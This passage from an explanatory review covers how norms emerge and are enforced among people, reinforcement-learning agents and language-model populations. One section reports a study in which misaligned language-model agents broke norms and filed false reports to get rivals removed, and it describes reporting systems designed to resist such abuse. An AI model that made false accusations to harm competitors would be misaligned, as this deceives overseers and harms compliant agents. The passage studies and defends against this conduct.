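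In the compliance condition, this is a violation cost that grows with how visibly somebody relies on the agent. It could explain where the motive comes from, which a fixed cost does not. It also suits duties better than bans, because the other agents in the orchard depend on the cleaner, whereas hardly anyone depends on a neighbour not facing east.

The feeling seems to work partly through self-control. In the Bial Foundation's *Does the perception of joint effort increase our willingness to persist* (2026), a press release about research the foundation funded, Michael says that seeing a partner's commitment doesn't necessarily make a task more enjoyable but strengthens the mental resources that help people stick to it. If so, adding a bonus to an agent's reward would only roughly imitate the feeling, because a person who has it would be just as tempted to quit but better at resisting the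 temptation.

People disagree about whether the feeling amounts to an obligation. *The Sense of Commitment in Joint Action* (Michael, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) compared participants in India and the UK, and found that those in India were far more likely to judge that someone was obliged to keep helping. In interviews for *Experiencing coordination and commitment in joint action* (Michael, Kabrel and colleagues, 2025), participants were very reluctant to say that people acting together had obligations to each other. They thought commitment depended on the relationship between the people involved. This is a problem for any explanation of norms among strangers, who have no relationship yet.

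A commitment to a partner can survive in a social dilemma because it does not depend on cleaning being profitable. However, a free rider that feels no commitment will still exploit a partner that does. Commitment is also likely to weaken as a group grows, because it becomes less clear who is relying on whom.

### Respecting a rule because it is a rule

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people follow a rule when it benefits no one, nobody is watching and breaking it pays. The online experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

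Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green. The instructions stated that the fastest players would earn the most, that players could move on at any time, and that the rule was to wait for green. Participants were anonymous and alone, and breaking the rule harmed no one and carried no penalty.

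Seventy per cent of participants waited at a traffic light. The share was 58% among those who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or not waiting. To check whether people's associations with traffic lights affected the result, Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross above a grey area, and 60% complied. Those who complied gave up about half of what they could have earned, whereas people give up about 28% of their possible gains in experiments where they can share money with a stranger.

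Related experiments produced similar figures:

| Participants | Task | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Nottingham | Traffic light | 60% |
| People aged 10 to 20 in Berlin | Traffic light | 53% |
| Americans on another website | Traffic light | 58% |
| Swedish survey panel | Grey area | 55% |
| People in five countries | Putting balls in the bucket that paid less | 56% |

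In another study with the bucket task, the same people took part twice, a month apart. The rates were 61% and 62%, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times.

The experimenter announced the rule, so participants had no doubt about what it was. In the orchard's terms, P was 1, so the experiment measures the violation cost. More than half of these people acted as if breaking a pointless rule would cost them more than about 50 cents. The experiments don't establish how many would still wait if waiting cost them $50.

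#### How much depends on other people

People have expectations about others even when they are alone. When Gächter and colleagues described the task to outside observers, about 90% thought most people would consider breaking the rule at least somewhat inappropriate. The typical observer guessed that 60% of players would comply, close to the actual rate.

To see whether such expectations matter, the researchers asked other participants what they would do at different levels of compliance. If at most a fifth of other people followed the rule, 28.5% would follow it. If more than four-fifths did, 56% would. Individuals fell into distinct types:

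- 20% followed the rule however few others did.
- 34% broke it however many others followed it.
- 31% followed it only once enough others did.
- 15% showed no consistent pattern.

Disapproval had a similar effect. Compliance rose from 35% when few people objected to violations to 56% when nearly everyone did.

These answers suggest what might happen if people kept adjusting to one another. If compliance rises in a straight line with expected compliance, from 28.5% at the low end to 56% at the high end, the two are equal at about 38%. In the larger pooled sample, the figure is about 47%. On this rough projection, a group that began at 60% would drift down to somewhere in that range and stay there. In the river example above, the group ended up at one extreme or the other. Here it would settle in between because some people always comply and others never do.

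An orchard agent watching such a group might still conclude that the group had no norm. In the forbidden apple example, an observer's belief in the norm rises only if at least 53% of the choices it sees are compliant. People can therefore follow a rule often enough to sustain it among themselves but too rarely for this kind of newcomer to learn it.

Gächter and colleagues also let participants watch up to six earlier players before choosing again. Without anyone to watch, 77% complied on this second attempt. Seeing only rule-followers made little difference. Seeing one rule-breaker among two or more players lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, and the share of rule-breakers mattered more than their number. When all six players broke the rule, 55% of participants still followed it. Some of the drop in compliance lasted when participants who had watched violations were later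 alone again.

Good and bad examples thus had very unequal effects, whereas in the orchard example one avoided apple and one theft almost cancel out. For people who already know a rule, seeing others follow it adds little, but seeing it broken gives them an excuse to break it too. In a separate test that supports this reading, people who had watched violations still thought it just as appropriate to follow the rule, but they judged breaking it less harshly.

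#### From a pointless rule to a social dilemma

Breaking the rule in the traffic light task affects nobody else, so the task is not a social dilemma. In a further experiment, breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Compliance rose only from 55% to 61%, so most of the people who protected the donation would probably have waited anyway. Gächter and colleagues also report that rule-followers are more likely to be conditional cooperators, who contribute in a social dilemma if others do.

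This is good evidence that many people have something like a violation cost, but weaker evidence about rules that nobody announces. An experimenter stated the rule in every version, and participants may have waited because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Gächter and colleagues reply that making a demand is part of what a rule is. That is fair for laws and orders, but in the orchard nobody makes the demand, and an agent has to infer it from its neighbours. The researchers leave rules that emerge from a group for future work.

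The motive is also unclear. The drop from 70% to 58% when people first thought about money suggests that some waited by default, which looks more like habit than respect. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* points out that people often comply for several reasons at once, which makes the main one hard to identify. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly thinks there is a powerful case that the human mind has a system dedicated to norms, but no convincing case yet that this system has its own motives.

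### Free riders among compliers

About a third of Gächter and colleagues' participants behaved like free riders, breaking the rule whatever others did. None of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's groups included such an agent, so the effect of adding one is worth working out.

In a group of three with one free rider, each of the two compliers watches one complier and the free rider. In the forbidden-apple example, one avoidance and one theft together lower the odds of the norm by about 5%. A complier that began 99% sure of the norm would fall below the 95% threshold after 34 such pairs and stop complying. The other complier would stop at about the same time if it had seen similar choices. Both would stop because they had become less sure that the group had the norm, not to retaliate.

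Norms are sturdier in larger groups. With four free riders among ten agents, each complier sees five of its nine neighbours comply, or 56%, which is just enough to keep its belief rising. With five free riders, each complier sees only 44% comply, and the norm fades. A norm can therefore survive even when a large minority of agents have no motive to follow it.

Free riders can still do better than the rest. In the river example, a free rider always earns 1 point more than a cleaner that faces the same partners. The orchard's agents never respond to this difference because their violation costs are fixed. Suppose instead that they copied whoever had gathered the most apples, as Puelma Touzel's agents copy more successful norms, or that owners replaced poor performers with copies of good ones. The violation cost would then disappear from the group, because it lowers an agent's harvest without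 benefiting the agent. A sense of commitment or a respect for rules would be just as vulnerable to this kind of selection.

Intrinsic motives can sustain cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma only among agents that have them and keep them. Even a selfish agent has a reason to comply by matching others, but only where the payoffs reward coordination, as in the restaurant game or, to a limited extent, in chicken. A free rider that would rather leave a river dirty will clean it only if something changes its rewards.

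## What punishment adds

As the river example showed, a large enough fine gives an agent a reason to comply even if it doesn't care about the rule. The best evidence that real groups need such penalties comes from experiments in which the same people faced a social dilemma with and without the power to punish.

### The same people, with and without fines

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a game that 112 students played anonymously in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

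| What the group does | A contributor earns | A free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
| Nobody contributes | | 20 |

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and some played the punishment rounds first. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to anyone in the group. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned punishment.

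Some students stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others joined a new random group every round. Even in the stable groups, players could not track one another from round to round, so nobody could build a reputation. If everyone were selfish and knew that the others were too, nobody would pay to punish and nobody would contribute.

| Condition | Average contribution, all ten rounds | Average contribution, last round |
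|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing groups, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Stable groups, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

By the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in stable groups contributed all 20 tokens, whereas 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been able to punish, so the threat alone was enough to change behaviour.

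The lowest contributors received the heaviest punishment. In stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, more than enough to make free riding unprofitable. A lone free rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it contributes. Three points reduce its earnings to 30.8 tokens and cost the other three players only 1 token each if they split the points equally.

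These results also weaken the objection that punishing creates a second dilemma, because people paid to punish strangers they were very unlikely to meet again. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a Macmillan textbook figure, summarises their 2002 experiment, in which a player could spend one unit of money to take three from another player. Contributions again rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it.

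### Why watching was not enough

In two extra sessions, Fehr and Gächter let players see every member's contribution but not punish anyone. Contributions were no higher than before, so a lack of information about what others were doing does not alone explain how the students behaved without punishment.

Not all of the players were selfish. In games of this kind, people typically begin by contributing 40–60% of what they have. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people cooperate as long as others do, and hate contributing while others free ride. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. A few selfish players can therefore reduce cooperation across the whole group.

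The orchard's agents would be more forgiving than people, because they stop complying only when they come to doubt that the norm exists. People also seem to mind being exploited, so a model that leaves out this reaction probably overestimates how well cooperation among people would last without punishment.

However, punishment was not enough to make people agree on how much to contribute. In the changing groups, contributions in the last round ranged from nothing to all 20 tokens, and only 14% of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. The stable groups mostly converged on 20. Players in both kinds of group could punish, but only those in stable groups had a shared history from which to learn what the others expected.

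The effect also depends on how predictable the punishment is. *The cost of noise*, a 2022 paper, reports an online experiment with 320 people in which fines averaged three times what the punisher paid, but varied randomly in size in some groups. Punishment did not sustain cooperation in those groups. Punishment can also support bad norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing was inefficient for the group, and punishment helped enforce the norm of contributing.

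### Agents that learn to punish

Before Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work, researchers had built artificial agents whose norms depended on punishment. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster and colleagues put eight agents in a world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of every further berry it eats drops to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

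Some groups had a rule against eating the poisonous colour. The program marked any agent that broke the rule, and the others could see the mark. Agents could fire a beam at each other. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when the rule was in place, and they learned in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. Punishment helped them learn to avoid the berry because a fine follows the offence much sooner than the poison takes effect.

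A third set of groups had an additional rule against a harmless berry. These agents avoided the poison better throughout training, although they had more to learn. The silly rule gave them more practice in recognising and hitting marked agents, a skill that both rules required. Some groups with only the useful rule also went back to hitting agents indiscriminately, which none of the groups with both rules did.

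The extra, silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Each justified punishment still lowered the group's total by 20 points, and the silly rule led to punishments that protected nobody. A silly rule could not help in this way in the orchard, because agents there do not have to learn how to punish.

The program set which berries were forbidden, so this experiment did not show how a group could arrive at its own rules. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied how a group could do so, using two games. In one, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and berries of a given colour grow faster when more patches have that colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Everyone gains if the group concentrates on one colour, but each agent would rather eat than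 plant. The other is a version of Clean Up in which agents must also concentrate on one of two kinds of pollution.

Every agent learns about all punishments in the group, including those it did not see. The method then works as follows:

1. Each agent trains a classifier, a small neural network that estimates from an image how likely the group is to punish what another agent has been doing.
2. If the agent punishes someone when that estimate is at least 50%, it receives a bonus.
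3. If it punishes someone when the estimate is lower, it pays a penalty twice as large as the bonus.
4. Agents learn by trial and error to avoid acts that bring punishment.

Early on, agents hit one another more or less at random. If they happen to hit blue planters slightly more often than red ones, the classifiers learn the pattern, and the bonus then leads agents to strengthen it. Like the orchard's agents, they turn an accidental pattern into a rule by acting as if it were one.

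Groups with this system concentrated more on one colour and earned more than groups without it. In the planting game, the gain came from punishing different behaviour, since these groups did not punish more than the others. The system did not select for good norms, though, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

Both experiments still needed a built-in motive to punish. Köster and colleagues' game rewards agents for hitting offenders, and Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents a bonus for punishing with the group. As with the orchard's violation cost, an owner could gain by leaving this motive out, because an agent that never stops to punish has more time to eat.

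### Three hundred steps against a hundred million

In the planting game, agents did most of their learning within the first 100 million steps, and training lasted up to about 500 million. The newcomer in the orchard learned most of its group's norms in 300 steps, over 300,000 times fewer. In Köster and colleagues' game, agents learned over many episodes of 1,000 steps each.

The comparison is uneven because the newcomer began with much more:

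| | Newcomer in the orchard | Agents in the planting game |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The complete state of the world | An image of 88 × 88 pixels, plus reports of punishments |
| Possible norms | 68 rules written in advance | Whatever a network can recognise in an image |
| Choosing actions | A planner and a model of the world | Trial and error from scratch |
| Norms at the start | Three experienced agents already follow them | None |

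The agents in the planting game spent much of their training learning to see, move, plant and aim. They also had to create a norm, whereas the newcomer joined a group that already had norms. The 300 steps therefore show how quickly an agent can pick out rules when it already understands its world, but not that watching is 300,000 times more efficient than learning from punishment.

To compare the two more fairly, researchers could give the other agents the same 68 rules and start counting only once those agents can move, eat and aim. They could also add punishment to the orchard and measure how much sooner the newcomer learns.

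The experiments do point to one advantage of watching that is unrelated to speed. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps. When they kept training them in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers had no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as something the group disapproved of. The newcomer in the orchard would not have this problem, because each avoided apple is evidence for the norm.

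### The two jobs of a sanction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply to the case for punishment by separating the evidence that a sanction provides from the motive it gives. Adding punishment to the earlier condition for compliance makes the difference clear:

P(ν) × C(ν) + q × F > G

As before, the first term is the agent's expected violation cost, and G is what it gains by breaking the norm. The new term is the probability q that others punish the violation, multiplied by the size F of the fine. A free rider has a violation cost of zero, so it complies only if q × F is greater than G. If a forbidden apple is worth 0.4 points more than the alternative and the fine is 2 points, others must punish more than a fifth of thefts for a free rider to comply.

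As evidence, a punishment can be worth many observations of compliance. Suppose agents punish half of all thefts if the norm holds, and only 1% if it does not, perhaps by mistake. With the other numbers from the forbidden-apple example, an observer that starts with a belief of 0.05 would update as follows:

| What the observer sees | Effect on the odds of the norm | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour avoids the apple | × 1.6 | 0.08 |
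| A neighbour takes it and is punished | × 30 | 0.61 |
| A neighbour takes it and nobody reacts | × 0.3 | 0.02 |

This observer would be convinced that a norm exists after seeing two punished thefts or 13 avoided apples. But punishment is such strong evidence only if agents rarely attack one another for other reasons. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents also attack to win a berry. If neighbours attacked after a quarter of thefts even without a norm, a punished theft would multiply the odds that a norm exists by only about 1.2, less than an avoided apple would.

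Punishment could also correct some of the newcomer's false beliefs. If agents crossed bare foreign ground and nobody punished them, the newcomer would have a reason to drop its supposed ban on entering it. Punishment would not help with the ban on moving beside a very dirty river, because nobody ever had a chance to break it.

The orchard experiments show that a newcomer can do without this evidence, though it makes many mistakes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the motive is harder to replace where no designer can build it in. This was true of Fehr and Gächter's experiment. An experimenter cannot build a violation cost into students, and seeing what everyone contributed did not help them cooperate.

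Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest three ways to add sanctions to their model. Agents could punish others with a beam, learn a response such as taking apples back from a thief, or follow a norm that obliges them to punish. Researchers could then vary the strength of the punishment to measure how much it serves as evidence of a norm and how much as a motive to follow it. They propose these experiments but do not report any.

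### When agents exploit enforcement

Giving agents the power to punish also gives them a way to harm their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with language models in three simulated settings. Agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished from a shared lake. They were told the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report violations. In the simplest system, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more.

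Half the agents were misaligned. The researchers had trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. These agents broke the norms more often than the rest, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against competitors. The system did little to protect compliant agents, which disappeared almost as fast as violators.

The same models reported mostly real violations in the fishing game. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish rival gains by having it removed. Dishonest enforcers can therefore enforce a norm accurately, but only when accurate reports serve their interests. Other misaligned agents, told to win at all costs, filed so many false reports in the same game that most agents were removed within three rounds.

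Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. In the first, a small language model checked each report before anyone was removed. The second also removed agents whose reports failed the check, but this punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse. The other two gave every agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, and f is the number that failed. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report someone, the system adds up their scores and checks the accusation only if the total reaches 2/3. An unreliable agent's reports therefore count for less, but a false report never removes the agent that made it.

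An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones, so the last system makes each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts as 3 failures, the second counts as 6, the third as 9, and so on.

| True reports | False reports | Reliability, simple score | Reliability, escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
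| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

An agent that lies half the time keeps most of its influence under the simple score. With escalating penalties, six agents at 0.13 would be needed to trigger a single check.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how well it removed violators without removing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. These are the results for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code:

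| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The system with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 cases, across three settings and four kinds of misaligned agent. Removing false reporters worked best when agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system, but did worse than chance in one of the other cases. A designer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would therefore do better with escalating penalties.

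The scores measure which agents a system removes, not whether the threat of removal makes the others behave better. The better systems also rely on a central checker, which a more capable agent might learn to fool. The agents in this experiment already knew the norms, so they needed enforcement only as a motive to follow them. Agents that had to infer the norms from punishment could learn the wrong rules from false accusations.

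### Which groups need enforcement

Whether a group needs enforcement depends on what its members gain by breaking a norm and on who controls their motives.

| Situation | Example | Is enforcement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching others is in everyone's interest | Choosing a restaurant | No |
| Breaking the norm pays, but one designer controls every agent | The orchard | No, if the designer builds in a strong enough motive |
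| Breaking the norm pays, and a minority have no motive to comply | A few free riders in a large orchard | Not for the norm to survive, but free riders keep their advantage |
| Breaking the norm pays, and members' motives differ or owners choose them | Fehr and Gächter's students, or competing companies' agents | Usually |

If agents copy whoever earns most, free riding spreads and the third case can turn into the fourth. People may abandon the norm sooner, as the students did, because they resent paying for others. Some people follow a rule whatever others do, but these experiments had too few of them to keep contributions high.

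Even when a group needs enforcement, the enforcement does not have to supply the whole motive. In the river example, a free rider cleans only if it expects to lose more than 1 point in fines. An agent that is 90% sure of the norm and has a violation cost of 0.8 already expects to lose 0.72 points by breaking it, so an expected fine of 0.3 points is enough to get that agent to clean.

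## Groups of people and of language models

The orchard's designers chose what its agents wanted, which rules they could consider and how they learned. People and language models already have their own motives and habits when they join a group. Researchers have seen groups of both settle on common rules that no outsider supplied, but mostly in games that reward players for matching one another. In these games, as in the restaurant game, a player who knows what the others will do gains by doing the same. Such experiments test whether a group can agree on the content of a rule, but are weak evidence about whether anyone would follow a rule that left them worse off.

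### Children with a new game

In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014) gave groups of three five-year-olds a game that no adult had explained. The children had to roll 20 marbles down a four-metre tube and into a bucket. One child had to turn a switch to release the marbles, another to bridge a hole in the tube with a hand, and a third to divert the marbles into the bucket with a finger. These three points were too far apart for one child to do everything alone. If at least ten marbles reached the bucket, every child won a prize.

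The experimenter pretended not to know how the tube worked and left the room. The children played seven times on each of two days. On the third day, the researchers split up the groups and put each experienced child with two children who had never played.

Göckeritz and colleagues counted "You must put the marble in there" as evidence that the children were treating their way of playing as a rule, but not "Put the marble in there", which might express only what one child wanted. They also noted whether a remark was about the present moment or about the game in general, as in "Marbles always go here". The children created norms about how the game should be played, and they used more general and objective language when passing them on to newcomers.

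This supports one part of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's proposal, that a learner treats what a group does as a rule for everyone. Earlier experiments that Göckeritz and colleagues review also support it. The children who objected to the puppet's "daxing" had been shown the game, but other children protested even when they had only happened to see an adult play and the adult had never mentioned a rule. In a 1949 study by Merei, groups of children who met a few times in the same room formed traditions so strong that a dominant older child who joined later could not change them.

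Unlike the orchard's agents, the children could talk. They told the newcomers the rules, so the newcomers did not have to infer them. Telling a child "that's not how it goes" also corrects the child, which is a mild form of enforcement. The game gave all three children the same prizes, so they had no reason to cheat. They also had a joint goal, unlike the players in most of the experiments below.

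### Strangers naming a face

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran an experiment in which players could not talk to each other. They recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, the computer paired players up, and both members of a pair typed a name for the face at the same time. According to Pacific Standard's *Whence 'Spam'?*, each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not. Players then saw their partner's choice and moved on to another partner. They did not know how many people were playing and were not rewarded for agreeing as a group.

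The researchers varied who could meet whom. The results here are for groups of 24:

| Partners | Pairs that matched | Players using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| The same four neighbours, arranged in a ring | Never above 75% in 25 rounds | About a third |
| The same four people, chosen at random | Never above 75% in 25 rounds | About a third |
| Anyone in the group | 100% | Everyone, by rounds 20 to 22 |

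People who kept meeting the same partners did better at first, and some groups matched half the time by the fourth round. But each cluster of neighbours settled on its own name and then had little reason to change. People who met someone new each time failed more often early on, which stopped local habits from forming, and eventually they all used one name. Penn Today's *Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise* (2015) reports that the same happened in groups of 48 and 96.

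The theory behind the experiment is the naming game, a model in which simple agents carry lists of names. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, set out its standard rules. At each step, a speaker says a name from its list to a listener, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their others. If not, the listener adds it. Three agents might reach agreement like this:

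| Meeting | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says "Anna" to B | B adds it | Anna | Anna | (empty) |
| C says "Beth" to B | B adds it | Anna | Anna, Beth | Beth |
| B says "Anna" to A | Match | Anna | Anna | Beth |
| A says "Anna" to C | C adds it | Anna | Anna | Beth, Anna |
| B says "Anna" to C | Match | Anna | Anna | Anna |

If B had said "Beth" to C in the third meeting, the group might have ended up with "Beth". As with the wolves and their sheep, an early accident decides the outcome and later choices reinforce it. When any agent can meet any other, the number of meetings a group of N agents needs to agree grows roughly as N^(3/2). A group ten times as large needs about 32 times as many meetings, or about three times as many per agent.

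These results are good evidence that people can agree on an arbitrary rule without an announcement or punishment. But each player only had to guess what the next partner would say, so a free rider with no interest in the group would have played the same way. The players also did not need joint intentionality, since they did not know there was a group with a goal to share.

### From one partner to a whole population

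A player who has learned one partner's habits still has to decide how much to expect the same habits from a stranger. The simulated cooks in Bayesian Delegation carry nothing they have learned from one kitchen to the next. The orchard's agents instead treat whatever one neighbour does as evidence about everyone.

In *From Partners to Populations* (2023), Robert Hawkins and colleagues model how people come to share the meanings of words. Each agent holds beliefs about what a particular partner means by a word, and separate, more general beliefs about what people in the community mean by it. Experience with one partner changes both, but changes the general beliefs less. When an agent meets a new partner, it starts from the general beliefs and then forms beliefs specific to that partner as they interact.

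Suppose a player calls an abstract shape "the skater". She thinks there is a 10% chance that this is the community's name for the shape. If it is, 90% of people use it; otherwise, only 20% do.

| Partners who turn out to use the name | Belief that the community shares it | Chance that the next stranger uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

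Once she knows that her first partner uses the name, only new partners can move her down the table, even if she plays another hundred rounds with the first. An orchard agent, by contrast, is just as sure of a norm after 13 avoided apples whether one neighbour or several avoided them, so it could easily mistake one neighbour's habit for a rule of the group.

When Hawkins and colleagues had people describe abstract shapes to a series of partners, the descriptions became shorter as each pair got used to each other. They grew longer again when the partner changed, but by less each time, as the model predicts.

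People may also carry over something more general than a particular rule to a new partner. In Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs of people had to pick the same colour from two on a screen. They came to rely on an arbitrary ranking of the colours, which they could use to choose from any two. When the researchers paired experienced players with beginners, the new pairs formed conventions faster but did not reproduce the experienced players' ranking. Perhaps the experienced players had learned that some ranking would help, but did not insist on their own. However, each pair had only one experienced player, so the beginner had no established group to learn from, unlike the newcomer in the orchard.

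### Language models play the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with copies of a language model. In a typical run, 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers gave each agent a record of its last five meetings but did not tell it that it belonged to a group. They also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so that agents could not coordinate by always picking the first one.

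With each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents settled on a single letter. With all but the oldest model, they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as groups of 24. In the classical naming game, the larger groups would have needed nearly three times as many rounds per agent as the smaller ones.

Some letters were more likely to win than others. In some cases this was because most agents, given the whole alphabet, picked A before they had met anyone. But groups also favoured one letter when their members started out neutral. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M. On their first move, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After that, an agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched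 to its partner's if it had not.

The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time at their third meeting. As more agents chose M, choosing it also led to more matches. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this preference.

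The same thing could happen with more important rules. An agent that seems neutral between two norms when a designer tests it alone may still favour one after particular experiences, and a group of such agents would amplify that preference.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They pointed out that the simulation's code contains the naming game's deletion rule, which leaves an agent with only the name that last matched. It is not surprising that an agent repeats a name when the program has removed its other options.

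Their main objection was that language models were trained on text about such experiments. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a known result. Disguising the letters would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg add that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others do.

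Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the deletion rule is a standard part of the game and acts only on pairs. Their interest was in how pairs that have settled on different letters come to agree. On the main objection, they made three points:

- Knowing that groups converge does not tell an agent which of ten equivalent letters to pick.
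- When asked, every model they tested thought that it was playing against one opponent, not a population. If agents had simply locked in their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would have stayed divided.
- Groups could be made to abandon a convention. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents even dropped one letter for another by themselves, which nobody following a script for a coordination game would do.

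The last point also counts against the complaint about the code. If the deletion rule had determined what agents said, a group that had fully agreed on one letter would have had no other letter to switch to. The reply is less convincing as a general defence, because a model might have learned in training how people adapt to changing partners, and imitate that too. Agreement would then still arise from the agents' interactions, but it would not be independent evidence for the theory of conventions.

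Copies of the same model may agree because they have the same preferences from the start, which is a simpler explanation than that they remember experiments. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found this in August in tests of 12 small open models. Groups of 24 agents chose from ten names, and a group counted as having formed a convention once 95% of its last 50 meetings were matches. Ten of the 12 models formed conventions, six of them after 50 meetings, the earliest the test could detect. For the five of these six with full records, each of the first 20 meetings was a match on the first name in the list.

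Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. With these lists, those five models took 75 to 129 meetings to reach agreement, and another model, Gemma 2, took 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Each meeting involves two of the 24 agents, so 75 to 129 meetings is roughly 6 to 11 per agent. The players in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment needed 20 to 22 rounds, though they could type any name they liked. The classical naming game took 2,076 meetings, or about 173 per agent.

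The shuffled groups still settled on the same name as before. Apparently, the agents shared a preference for the name itself, not just for the top of the list, but it was too weak to produce agreement without some adjustment. The same doubt applies to the three identical learners in the orchard experiment. Bin Tareaf's control only partly separates the two explanations. An experimenter could remove shared preferences altogether by relabeling the names differently for each agent, as Other-Play does in training, or by mixing different models in one group.

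The agreement was also fragile. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same information. A smaller version of Llama 3.1 than the one Ashery and colleagues used never formed a convention until Bin Tareaf told its agents to be self-interested, after which it always did. This would be expected in a game where agents benefit individually from coordinating.

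### Larger groups leave less to chance

Although conventions are arbitrary, copies of one language model can still be certain to settle on a particular one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible short history. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size without running the models at every step.

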